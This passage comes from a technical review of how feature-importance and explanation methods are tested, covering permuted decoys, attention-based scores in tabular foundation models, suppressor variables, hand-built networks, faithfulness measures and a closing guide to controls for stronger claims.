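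The interaction-only response shows how severe this overfitting was. No single feature can improve the prediction there, so the absolute values of the estimated marginal importances should add up to zero. As a share of the outcome's variance, they added up to 0.07 for TabPFN-3, 0.32 for TabICLv2, and between 1.7 and 6.5 for the boosted trees. The highest total, for XGBoost, is about 0.2 per feature, given an average of 30 features. Most of that must come from models that predicted worse than a constant would, typically by about a fifth of the outcome's variance.

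LOCO also reuses the settings, but removing one feature out of 10 or 50 changes the task much less than keeping only one feature. This smaller change is consistent with the closer results for conditional importance. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen acknowledge that separate tuning could change the comparison, but they did not test this.

The boosted trees performed clearly best in one scenario, which had an interaction-only response, 1,000 rows, 50 features and a correlation of 0.9. For conditional importance, their average F1 was 0.75, against 0.67 for TabPFN-3 and 0.57 for TabICLv2. Fifteen features are labeled relevant in this scenario, and ten of them belong to redundant pairs. By the study's formulas, each of those ten adds only about 1% of the predictable variance when all the other features are available. The test therefore mostly measured whether a model could distinguish very small contributions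 from none, and it isn't clear why the trees did this better.

### Attention scores as importances

LOCO needs one extra model per feature, which is impractical for a table with 30,000 genes. Some foundation models offer a score that takes less computation. These models are transformers, which repeatedly update the representation of each cell in the table by mixing in information from other cells. Attention weights determine how much each cell contributes. A feature may be important for the prediction if it gets a large weight when the model updates the cell that holds a row's label.

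*TabPFN-Wide* (Kolberg, Kreuer and colleagues, 2025) and *TabOmics* (López-García, Bote-Curiel and colleagues, 2026) both used this idea. TabPFN-Wide is a version of TabPFN v2 with further training on synthetic tables of up to 5,000 features. TabOmics is a separate small model trained only on synthetic tables. To score a feature, TabOmics takes the attention weight from a row's label cell to the cell that holds the feature, and averages it over all test rows and all 72 attention heads, the parts of the network that compute these weights (six in each of 12 layers). With 200 test rows, a score averages 14,400 weights. TabPFN-Wide also averages over the training rows, which made almost no difference when López-García and colleagues tried it.

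Both studies generated tables with 50 training rows and 3, 5 or 7 relevant features. All other columns were independent noise. Kolberg and colleagues used 200 to 5,000 features and measured recall among the top $k$, where $k$ was the true number of relevant features. By this measure, attention scores did about as well as the MDI of a random forest with 200 trees.

López-García and colleagues extended the test to 30,000 features, added 200 test rows, and measured recovery AUROC on 15 tables at each width.

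| Measure | 200 features | 30,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery AUROC, random forest MDI | 0.728 | 0.532 |
| Recovery AUROC, TabOmics attention | 0.828 | between 0.826 and 0.859 |
| Recovery AUROC, TabPFN-Wide attention | 0.884 | within 0.019 of TabOmics |
| Prediction AUROC, TabOmics | 0.764 | between 0.636 and 0.652 |
| Prediction AUROC, TabPFN-Wide | 0.781 | 0.484 |

TabOmics ranked the features significantly better than the forest at every width, while the two attention scores did not differ significantly at any.

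Tied scores probably explain much of the forest's decline. A bootstrap sample of 50 rows contains about 32 different rows, so a tree can make at most about 31 splits. If the forest had 100 trees, the software's default and the number used in the study's prediction tests, it made at most about 3,100 splits. At least 26,900 of the 30,000 columns would then have a score of exactly zero. Each split is also chosen from only 173 random columns, so most splits have no relevant column available. If the forest never uses a relevant feature, that feature ties with nearly all the noise, which pulls the AUROC toward 0.5. A forest with many more trees might do better.

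Ties could also explain why the earlier study found no difference between the forest and attention. If a forest uses only the two strongest features, its recall may match that of a method that ranks the same two highest. Attention gives every column a nonzero score, so it can raise its AUROC by ranking the other relevant features above most of the noise.

Even with an AUROC of 0.83, a relevant feature ranks below 17% of the noise columns on average, which is about 5,000 columns in a table this wide.

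At 30,000 features, TabPFN-Wide predicted no better than chance but still ranked the features well. One possible reason is that the attention weights within a row add up to 1. If each of five relevant features received ten times as much attention as a typical noise column, that would be enough for a perfect ranking. But the five together would receive less than 0.2% of the total attention, and noise would dominate the information that reaches the label cell.

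### A partial answer key for real genes

López-García and colleagues also ranked genes in real cancer data. In two of the eight tasks, the labels were breast cancer subtypes that a standard procedure assigns from the activity of 50 genes, called PAM50. Those genes are known to be relevant because the procedure uses them. The other genes, about 18,000 to 20,500 per table, are not decoys, and they can't be assumed irrelevant because many are correlated with the 50.

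The table gives the average number of PAM50 genes in the top ten for each of the two data sets. For all eight tasks, it also gives the overlap between the top 100 genes from different training folds (shared genes divided by all genes in either list) and the AUROC of a logistic regression that uses only the top 50 genes.

| Ranking method | PAM50 genes, MLOmics | PAM50 genes, Shamir | Overlap | Prediction AUROC |
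|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabOmics attention | 4.8 | 4.2 | 0.34 | 0.955 |
| TabPFN-Wide attention | 4.2 | 4.4 | 0.38 | 0.956 |
| Random forest MDI | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.14 | 0.949 |
| Single-gene test (ANOVA) | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.927 |
| Random genes | – | – | – | 0.884 |

A random list of ten genes would contain about 0.03 PAM50 genes on average, so even the forest did far better than chance. The single-gene test produced by far the most stable lists, but in one data set it found almost none of the PAM50 genes. Prediction results were nearly the same for the attention scores and the forest, so judging rankings only by prediction would have missed the difference in how many PAM50 genes the methods found. Fifty randomly chosen genes reached 0.884 and the full set reached 0.953, so information about the subtypes is spread across many genes.

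### Attention when features are correlated

The synthetic tests of TabPFN-Wide and TabOmics contained no proxies. In *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, Hu and Ghelichi (2026) tested TabPFN separately with independent noise and with correlated features. Their tables had two relevant features and 1,500 training rows.

In the noise test, the researchers raised the total number of features from 4 to 512. The two relevant features stayed in the top two by attention throughout, and prediction accuracy stayed high. In a separate test with 14 noise columns and 6,000 rows, the relevant features kept their ranks even when 35% of the labels were wrong.

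The correlation test kept the table at 512 features but replaced between 1 and 128 of the noise columns with nonlinear transformations of the two relevant features. Predictions remained just as accurate, but a relevant feature sometimes dropped out of the top two in importance. With eight transformed features in the table, one relevant feature also dropped out of the top two by SHAP value.

The transformed features are proxies, so whether this is an error depends on what the method is meant to identify. Hu and Ghelichi describe them as alternative ways of capturing the same signal, and warn that they make it hard to identify the true explanatory variables.

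One weakness of the study is that the relevant features were always in the first two columns. TabPFN v2 marks each column position with a fixed random code, so if it favored the first positions, its results here would look better than they should. López-García and colleagues shuffled the columns when they tested TabOmics because it uses similar codes. The study also only increased the number of training rows, up to 12,000, so it didn't cover the small samples in which chance correlations are strongest.

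### Patterns across the studies

The next table lists the irrelevant features in each test, and adds the two studies from earlier sections that shuffled real columns.

| Study | What it compared | Rows | Irrelevant features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | MDI and corrected versions | 1,000 | independent, many with more categories than the relevant ones |
| Passemiers and colleagues | network-based, tree-based and other methods | 1,000 | independent noise; correlated features in one task |
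| Eisenberg and colleagues | explanations of single predictions | 900 or 1,800 for training | independent noise |
| Yasenov and Adams-Cohen | foundation models, boosted trees, elastic net | 200 or 1,000 for training | independent noise and proxies |
| Kolberg and colleagues | attention and forest MDI | 50 | independent noise |
| López-García and colleagues | attention and forest MDI | 50 for training | independent noise |
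| Hu and Ghelichi | attention and SHAP for one model | 1,500 to 12,000 for training | independent noise; nonlinear proxies |
| Zhao and colleagues | predictions of foundation models | up to 1,000 | permuted decoys |
| Paillard and colleagues | two ways of combining models | 572 | permuted genes |

Independent noise is no longer much of a problem for a good foundation model given a thousand rows or more. TabPFN ranked both relevant features above 510 noise columns, and in tests by Zhao and colleagues, most foundation models lost almost no accuracy with seven permuted decoys per feature. Tests that use only such decoys now reveal differences only when the table has very few rows or very many columns. Correlated features still cause mistakes, or at least disputed rankings, at sample sizes where noise does not.

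Random forests were among the more reliable methods on tables with 1,000 rows and up to 2,048 features, but performed only about as well as guessing on tables with 50 rows and 30,000 features. A recommendation based on one of these tests may therefore not hold for a table with different numbers of rows and features.

Much better predictions sometimes improved the ranking of features only slightly. On the interaction-only response, the two foundation models' avoidable prediction error was 22% and 27% of the outcome's variance, against 40% to 55% for the boosted trees. Yet LOCO found the features with conditional importance about equally well with all of them, with F1 scores of 0.82 for both foundation models and between 0.79 and 0.83 for the boosted trees.

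Yasenov and Adams-Cohen's design comes closest to the full test, with two training sizes, proxies, and noise columns equivalent to shuffled copies. But they count mistakes involving proxies and noise in the same F1 score. For structural and conditional importance, where proxies and noise columns both have a true value of zero, their published averages don't show which of them were mistaken for relevant features.

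## What a score says about the reliability of explanations

Suppose an importance method ranks the relevant features above nearly all the decoys, with a recovery AUROC of 0.95. Users who trust its explanations on their own data because of this score are also assuming that the list of known relevant features and the method's output describe the same thing, that a good ranking of columns implies good explanations of other kinds, and that a result for a generated outcome carries over to a real one. Each of these assumptions can be false even when the score is perfect.

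### Keys that describe data, methods that describe models

Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024) distinguish data-centric from model-centric importance in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*. Data-centric importance, like population importance, does not depend on any trained model, while model-centric importance is how much a particular model uses a feature. A decoy test scores methods against data-centric importance, but SHAP, permutation importance and MDI are computed from a fitted model.

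In the patient table, cough and fever are relevant and fatigue is a proxy for fever. Suppose one model learned to use cough and fever, and another, trained on an unlucky sample, learned to use cough and fatigue. An importance method may describe either model correctly or incorrectly. The table gives an example of each case, with the recovery AUROC over all eight columns.

| | Correct description of the model | Incorrect description |
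|---|---|---|
| Model uses cough and fever | cough and fever score highest: 1 | fatigue scores above fever: 0.92 |
| Model uses cough and fatigue | cough and fatigue score highest, the rest zero: 0.71 | cough and fever score highest: 1 |

The correct description of the second model gets the lowest of the four scores, while the incorrect description gets a perfect score because the method's error cancels the model's. A method could get that score by ignoring the model and ranking the columns by their correlation with the outcome. That ranking would be right for a researcher studying the disease, but it would mislead an engineer trying to find out why the model fails on tired patients without a fever.

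A poor score may be the fault of the explanation method or of the model, an ambiguity that Akhavan Rahnama (2023) calls the blame problem in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*. Tests on graph neural networks, which make predictions about data made of linked nodes, such as molecules, have produced both misleadingly low and misleadingly high scores. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes how a poorly trained network can make a good explanation method look bad, while a trivial method that highlights a node's nearest neighbors can score well without reflecting the network's reasoning. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) calls it incorrect to score an explanation against known features that the network does not rely on.

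Redundant features cause a milder form of the problem. A model that uses only one of two redundant features may predict just as well as one that uses both, but a correct explanation of that model gives the unused feature zero importance, even though it is relevant. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) argue that an evaluation must count such a model as equally correct. Their performance measures therefore penalize importance assigned to irrelevant features more than importance missing from relevant ones, though they acknowledge this does not fully solve the problem.

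### Suppressor variables

Clark, Wilming and Haufe count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome or linked to it by construction. On this view, a feature can be useful to a model without being important. The standard example is a suppressor variable, which carries no information about the outcome by itself but helps a model cancel noise in another feature.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a version with two features. Let $s$ be the signal to predict and $d$ an unrelated disturbance:

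$$x_1=s+d,\qquad x_2=d,\qquad s=x_1-x_2$$

For example, $x_1$ could be the weight of a dressed patient, $x_2$ the weight of the clothes, and $s$ the patient's body weight. If people of all sizes wear similar clothes, $x_2$ can't predict body weight on its own, but subtracting it from $x_1$ gives body weight exactly. The best linear model has coefficients of 1 and −1, so a user who reads the size of a coefficient as importance would call the two features equally important.

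The four definitions of population importance give different values for this suppressor. If $s$ and $d$ are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1, the values are as follows.

| Target | $x_1$ | $x_2$ (suppressor) |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | 1 | 1 |
| Marginal | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shapley | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Conditional | 1 | 0.5 |

Only marginal importance gives the suppressor a score of zero, but it also misses features that are predictive only in combination, as in the pure interaction $Y=ZW+\varepsilon$. Martin and Haufe (2026), who share the concern about suppressors, concede in *cc-Shapley* that scoring features one at a time is insufficient for this reason.

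Most decoy tests contain no suppressors of this kind. When the tester computes the outcome from columns that stay in the table, an irrelevant column can't improve a model that has already learned the rule. A permuted decoy can't cancel noise either, because permuting shuffles its values across rows. To include a suppressor, the tester can generate the outcome from a column $X$, replace $X$ in the table with $X+d$, and add $d$ as a separate column.

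Clark, Wilming and Haufe placed simple block shapes on noisy backgrounds and trained three types of classifier to tell the shapes apart. When they smoothed the noise, neighboring pixels became correlated, so pixels outside a shape could act as suppressors, helping a model remove noise from pixels inside it. They tested 16 explanation methods, and popular ones often failed to do significantly better than random scores or simple edge-detection filters. Explanations for the same task also differed greatly between types of classifier.

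### Hand-built models

The opposing view is that an explanation should describe the model, including its use of suppressors. A model that computes $x_1-x_2$ depends on $x_2$, so if a nurse records the clothes as 2 kilograms too heavy, the prediction will be 2 kilograms too low. Someone checking the model needs to know this, and would not learn it from a method that gave $x_2$ a score of zero.

Testing a method by this standard requires a model whose behavior the tester already knows. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small neural networks by hand so that each network performs one simple kind of calculation. They compare the explanations with the contributions that follow from that calculation. They also train ordinary networks on the same data, which shows how much of an error comes from training.

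In the interaction test, the weight of each numerical feature depends on a yes-or-no feature. In the cancellation test, some features switch off the effect of others. The table gives the mean squared error of the importance scores, averaged over five trials.

| Method | Interaction, hand-built | Interaction, trained | Cancellation, hand-built | Cancellation, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0 | 0.084 | 0.175 | 0.060 |
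| Shapley value sampling | 0.073 | 0.074 | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.128 | 0.131 | 0.470 | 0.574 |
| LIME | 0.099 | 0.104 | 0.179 | 0.253 |

In the interaction test, integrated gradients made no error on the hand-built network, so its error on the trained network probably arose because that network had not learned the rule exactly. The two Shapley methods had nearly the same error on both networks, so training was not the main cause of their error. Part of it may arise because Shapley values, by definition, divide the credit for an interaction among the features involved.

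In the cancellation test, integrated gradients did worse on the hand-built network, where a cancelled feature leaves a gradient of zero. Lee, Wong and colleagues suspect that trained networks spread the cancellation over many neurons, which would make the problem less severe. They accept that results on hand-built networks may not represent performance on real ones.

Hand-built models can also expose software errors. In one of the networks, some features add the same amount to every class and so can't affect the predicted probabilities. DeepLIFT had an error score of 62.9 on this network, while the other methods scored zero. Lee, Wong and colleagues traced the error to Captum, a widely used software library, which applied a normalization step in the wrong place. Correcting this reduced the error to zero. The faulty code had scored 0.002 on the trained network, so a test that used only trained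 models would have missed the bug.

A tester with a decoy table can do something similar by writing a model that uses one of the decoys. A method that describes models correctly should give that decoy a high score. Akhavan Rahnama recommends a less artificial test, explaining an interpretable model, such as a logistic regression, and comparing the result with importance scores taken from the model itself.

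Testers must still define what counts as a correct description. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several non-equivalent measures of faithfulness, meaning agreement between an explanation and the model. One removes the top features and records how far the prediction drops, while another keeps only those features. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) traces such differences to three choices: which altered inputs to try, how to judge the model's response to each, and how to combine the judgments.

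The choice of test can decide the result even for a very simple model. Suppose a model outputs 1 if either of two features is active, and both are. Removing one feature doesn't change the output, so a test that removes features one after another will give the first one no importance, as *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) points out.

### A test of whether informativeness drives importance

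Both positions assume that importance scores respond mainly to the data or to what the model has learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this assumption with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. They made three versions of the data by adding a translucent watermark to some of the images:

- In the informative version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark.
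- In the balanced version, half the images of each animal had it.
- In the third version, no image had it.

The neural networks trained on the informative version learned to use the watermark. Their classification AUROC was 0.92 on similar test images but fell to 0.79 on balanced ones, where the watermark no longer helped.

The researchers then used five methods, including integrated gradients and a version of SHAP, to explain every network's predictions for the same test images with and without the watermark. They divided the average importance inside the watermark area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was about 2 with the watermark and about 1 without it, whichever version the network had been trained on. The presence of the watermark accounted for between 45% and 67% of the variation in the ratio, while whether the network had learned from informative or balanced watermarks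 accounted for only 2% to 3%. The watermark's importance was highest in networks trained on images without watermarks.

The scores seemed to respond mostly to visually prominent parts of the image. An edge-detection filter, which uses no trained network, highlighted the watermark similarly. When the researchers reversed the color coding so that dark pixels had the high values, the pictures looked the same, but two of the methods gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. Such methods often measure a feature's contribution relative to an input of zero, so they attribute little to a pixel whose value is already near zero.

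These results fit neither position well, because the scores did not closely follow either the information in the watermark or the network's use of it. But they cover only images, one type of network and default settings. The researchers also did not control how much importance the animals should have received, and they do not rule out that informativeness plays some part.

In tables, permuted decoys offer some protection against rewarding a method that only responds to raw values. Such a method might give a column with large values a high score, but the column's shuffled copy has exactly the same values, so the two would tie. If the relevant features were chosen at random, the method's AUROC for separating them from the decoys would average 0.5. Random-noise decoys give this protection only if the tester matches their values to those of the original columns.

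### Single predictions, sizes, signs and causes

A method can rank features correctly over the whole table and still be wrong about every row. Suppose half the patients are women, and the outcome depends on blood pressure for women and equally strongly on cholesterol for men. A method that attributed every woman's prediction to cholesterol and every man's to blood pressure would give both features high average scores. If all other columns scored zero, its AUROC for the whole table would be 1. Finding this error requires a key that lists the relevant features for each row, like the one Eisenberg and colleagues used.

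An average over a neighborhood can also hide errors near the case being explained. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) trained a neural network on 2,000 two-dimensional points and chose 50 locations near its decision boundary. Around each location, he drew random points and fitted a simple logistic model to the network's predictions for them. The simple model's skill is the fraction by which its error is lower than that of a constant prediction. Skill averaged 0.74 over the full neighborhoods but only 0.26 close to their centers. Only about 4% of the random points fall within 0.3 units of the center, so the overall figure hardly reflects the area being explained. Burger also notes that a simple model that matches the network well will reproduce its mistakes.

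AUROC also does not measure the sizes of the scores, so they need a separate measure, such as the error in relative size. Recovery tests usually do not check signs either. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) provides evidence that the sizes and signs of scores can differ in accuracy. It applied SHAP to 116 features extracted from the internal activity of a language model, then altered each feature to measure its actual effect. For a linear predictor, the correlation between SHAP's scores and the measured effects was 0.256 for size but −0.054 for direction, and the correlation for direction was not statistically significant. The predictor's own weights had a higher correlation for direction, 0.410.

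Even a correct sign can suggest a wrong cause. Martin and Haufe give the example of patients who eat breakfast before a diabetes test. Blood glucose is

$$G=85+0.4\,C+40\,Y+U$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate eaten in grams, $Y$ is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for others, and $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of 10. In the example, 15% of patients have diabetes, and breakfast is unrelated to it. For a patient with a glucose reading of 125, the probability of diabetes works out at 96% after 20 grams of carbohydrate but only 3% after 60 grams, because the larger breakfast accounts for more of the reading. Shapley values therefore show carbohydrate lowering the predicted risk. This is right as a description of the prediction, but it doesn't mean that a large breakfast protects anyone from diabetes.

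Martin and Haufe propose a version of Shapley values that treats the other features as if someone had set them by intervention rather than observed them. Setting the glucose level directly would break its link to both breakfast and diabetes, so carbohydrate gets a score of zero. The calculation requires knowing which variables cause which. The usual decoy test can't show whether a method distinguishes causes from effects, because the tester computes the outcome from the features, which makes every relevant feature a cause. In the diabetes example, glucose is the most informative feature, but it is an effect of the outcome.

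### Carrying a result over to another table

Gevaert and colleagues measured the quality of explanations on eight image data sets and found that results from one often did not generalize to another. They recommend testing methods separately for each use. *Position* (2026), on models of DNA sequences, likewise found that faithfulness varied considerably between methods and tasks. In two tasks, no method reliably identified the positions that drove the predictions.

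A change in the population can alter the true importances too. If the clinic in the diabetes example starts enforcing fasting, every patient's carbohydrate intake is zero and the column carries no information. A previously correct ranking would then be wrong for new patients, even though the method had not changed.

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how much an explanation changes under small disturbances, such as input noise, redundant features, retraining or a mild shift in the data. If the average change is $\Delta$, the reliability index is $1/(1+\Delta)$. The paper presents this index as a complement to tests of correctness. A method that returned the same ranking for every table would have a $\Delta$ of zero and a perfect index, even if that ranking was wrong.

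One of these disturbances, redundant features, is the subject of a stress test in *MCIR* from October 2026. The researchers simulated 4,000 records of household electricity use with the rule

$$Y=5B+2.5H+1.2F+1.5BH-0.8S^2+\varepsilon$$

where $B$ is the base load, $H$ is heating and cooling, $F$ is the fridge and $S$ is solar power. They added up to 40 near-copies of $B$, each with a little noise of its own. They then checked how far each method's ranking of the four original features moved from the ranking it gave without copies. Four features form six pairs, and the table converts the published results into the average number of pairs whose order was reversed, assuming no ties.

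| Copies of $B$ | MCIR | Mutual information | PCIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 | 0 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 4 | 3 |
| 20 | 1.4 | 3.8 | 3 |
| 40 | 1.6 | 4 | 3 |

MCIR measures how much information a feature adds beyond a few closely related ones. Mutual information scores each feature alone, and PCIR is an earlier measure from the same line of research. MCIR's ranking was the most stable with ten or more copies, but not with five.

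A correct ranking may change when the copies are added. The copies leave the marginal importance of $B$ unchanged, but they reduce its conditional importance to almost nothing, because any copy can replace it. If $B$ ranked first before, a perfect measure of conditional importance would now rank it last, reversing three of the six pairs. Its Shapley importance would also fall, since 40 copies would leave $B$ with roughly a forty-first of the credit it would otherwise get. The analysis of MCIR itself shows that a feature's score falls as a copy of it becomes more accurate, so we should expect some reversals. The test can't distinguish these changes from errors, because it compares each method's ranking with its earlier one rather than with a new answer key.

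The figures for mutual information raise a further doubt, because this measure considers one feature at a time and extra columns can't change its scores if the model's output stays the same. The reversals must have another cause, such as retraining the model with the copies or noise in the estimates. A better-controlled test would report how much the model's output changed, recompute the key after adding the copies, and compare each method with the kind of importance it is meant to measure.

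Sengupta and colleagues, by contrast, argue that recording a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit should not change which factor appears important. A user who agrees can remove or shuffle duplicate features together.

### A reading guide

A low AUROC against permuted decoys reflects the whole combination of model, importance method and number of rows. A user with a similar table should not rely on feature rankings from that combination, whichever part is at fault.

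The tester can use Zhao and colleagues' prediction-shift measure to help determine whether the model uses the decoys or the feature-importance method wrongly assigns them importance.

A high AUROC against permuted decoys shows that the combination can separate informative features from uninformative columns for the rules and sample sizes tested, but stronger claims need additional controls.

| Claim | Added control | Supporting result |
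|---|---|---|
| The method describes models correctly | a hand-built model, perhaps one that uses a decoy | scores match the model's known behavior |
| The scores depend on the model | random values in place of the model's learned parameters | scores change substantially |
| The model ignores the decoys | shuffling one decoy at a time in the fitted model | predictions barely move |
| The method can tell relevant features from correlated ones | proxies | high AUROC against the proxies alone |
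| The method treats repeated information as its definition implies | near-copies of a relevant feature | scores match a recomputed key |
| The method credits only features associated with the outcome | a suppressor | the suppressor scores near zero |
| Explanations of single predictions are correct | a rule that differs between groups of rows | high AUROC within each row |
| Signs are correct | a rule with known positive and negative effects | signs match the rule |

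*Evaluating Explainability* (2025) describes versions of the first two controls. The second control would detect a method that ignores the model and ranks columns by their correlation with the outcome. A low AUROC against proxies is a clear failure only if the target assigns proxies no importance.

No method can meet every standard in the table. If a model computes $x_1-x_2$, where $x_2$ is a suppressor, a method that describes the model correctly must give $x_2$ a high score, but a method that credits only features associated with the outcome must give it zero. Users therefore have to decide whether they want to learn about the model or the data before they choose which controls matter.

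A user who wants to know whether a method is reliable on a particular dataset can run the test as a plasmode simulation, which keeps the real feature columns and generates outcomes from a known rule. The simulation should train on as many rows as the user has for training the real model. Because the real rule is unknown, the user should generate outcomes from several rules, such as a sum, a threshold and an interaction. If the method does well on only some of them, the user needs a reason to believe that the real outcome follows a rule similar to those before trusting the method's explanation.
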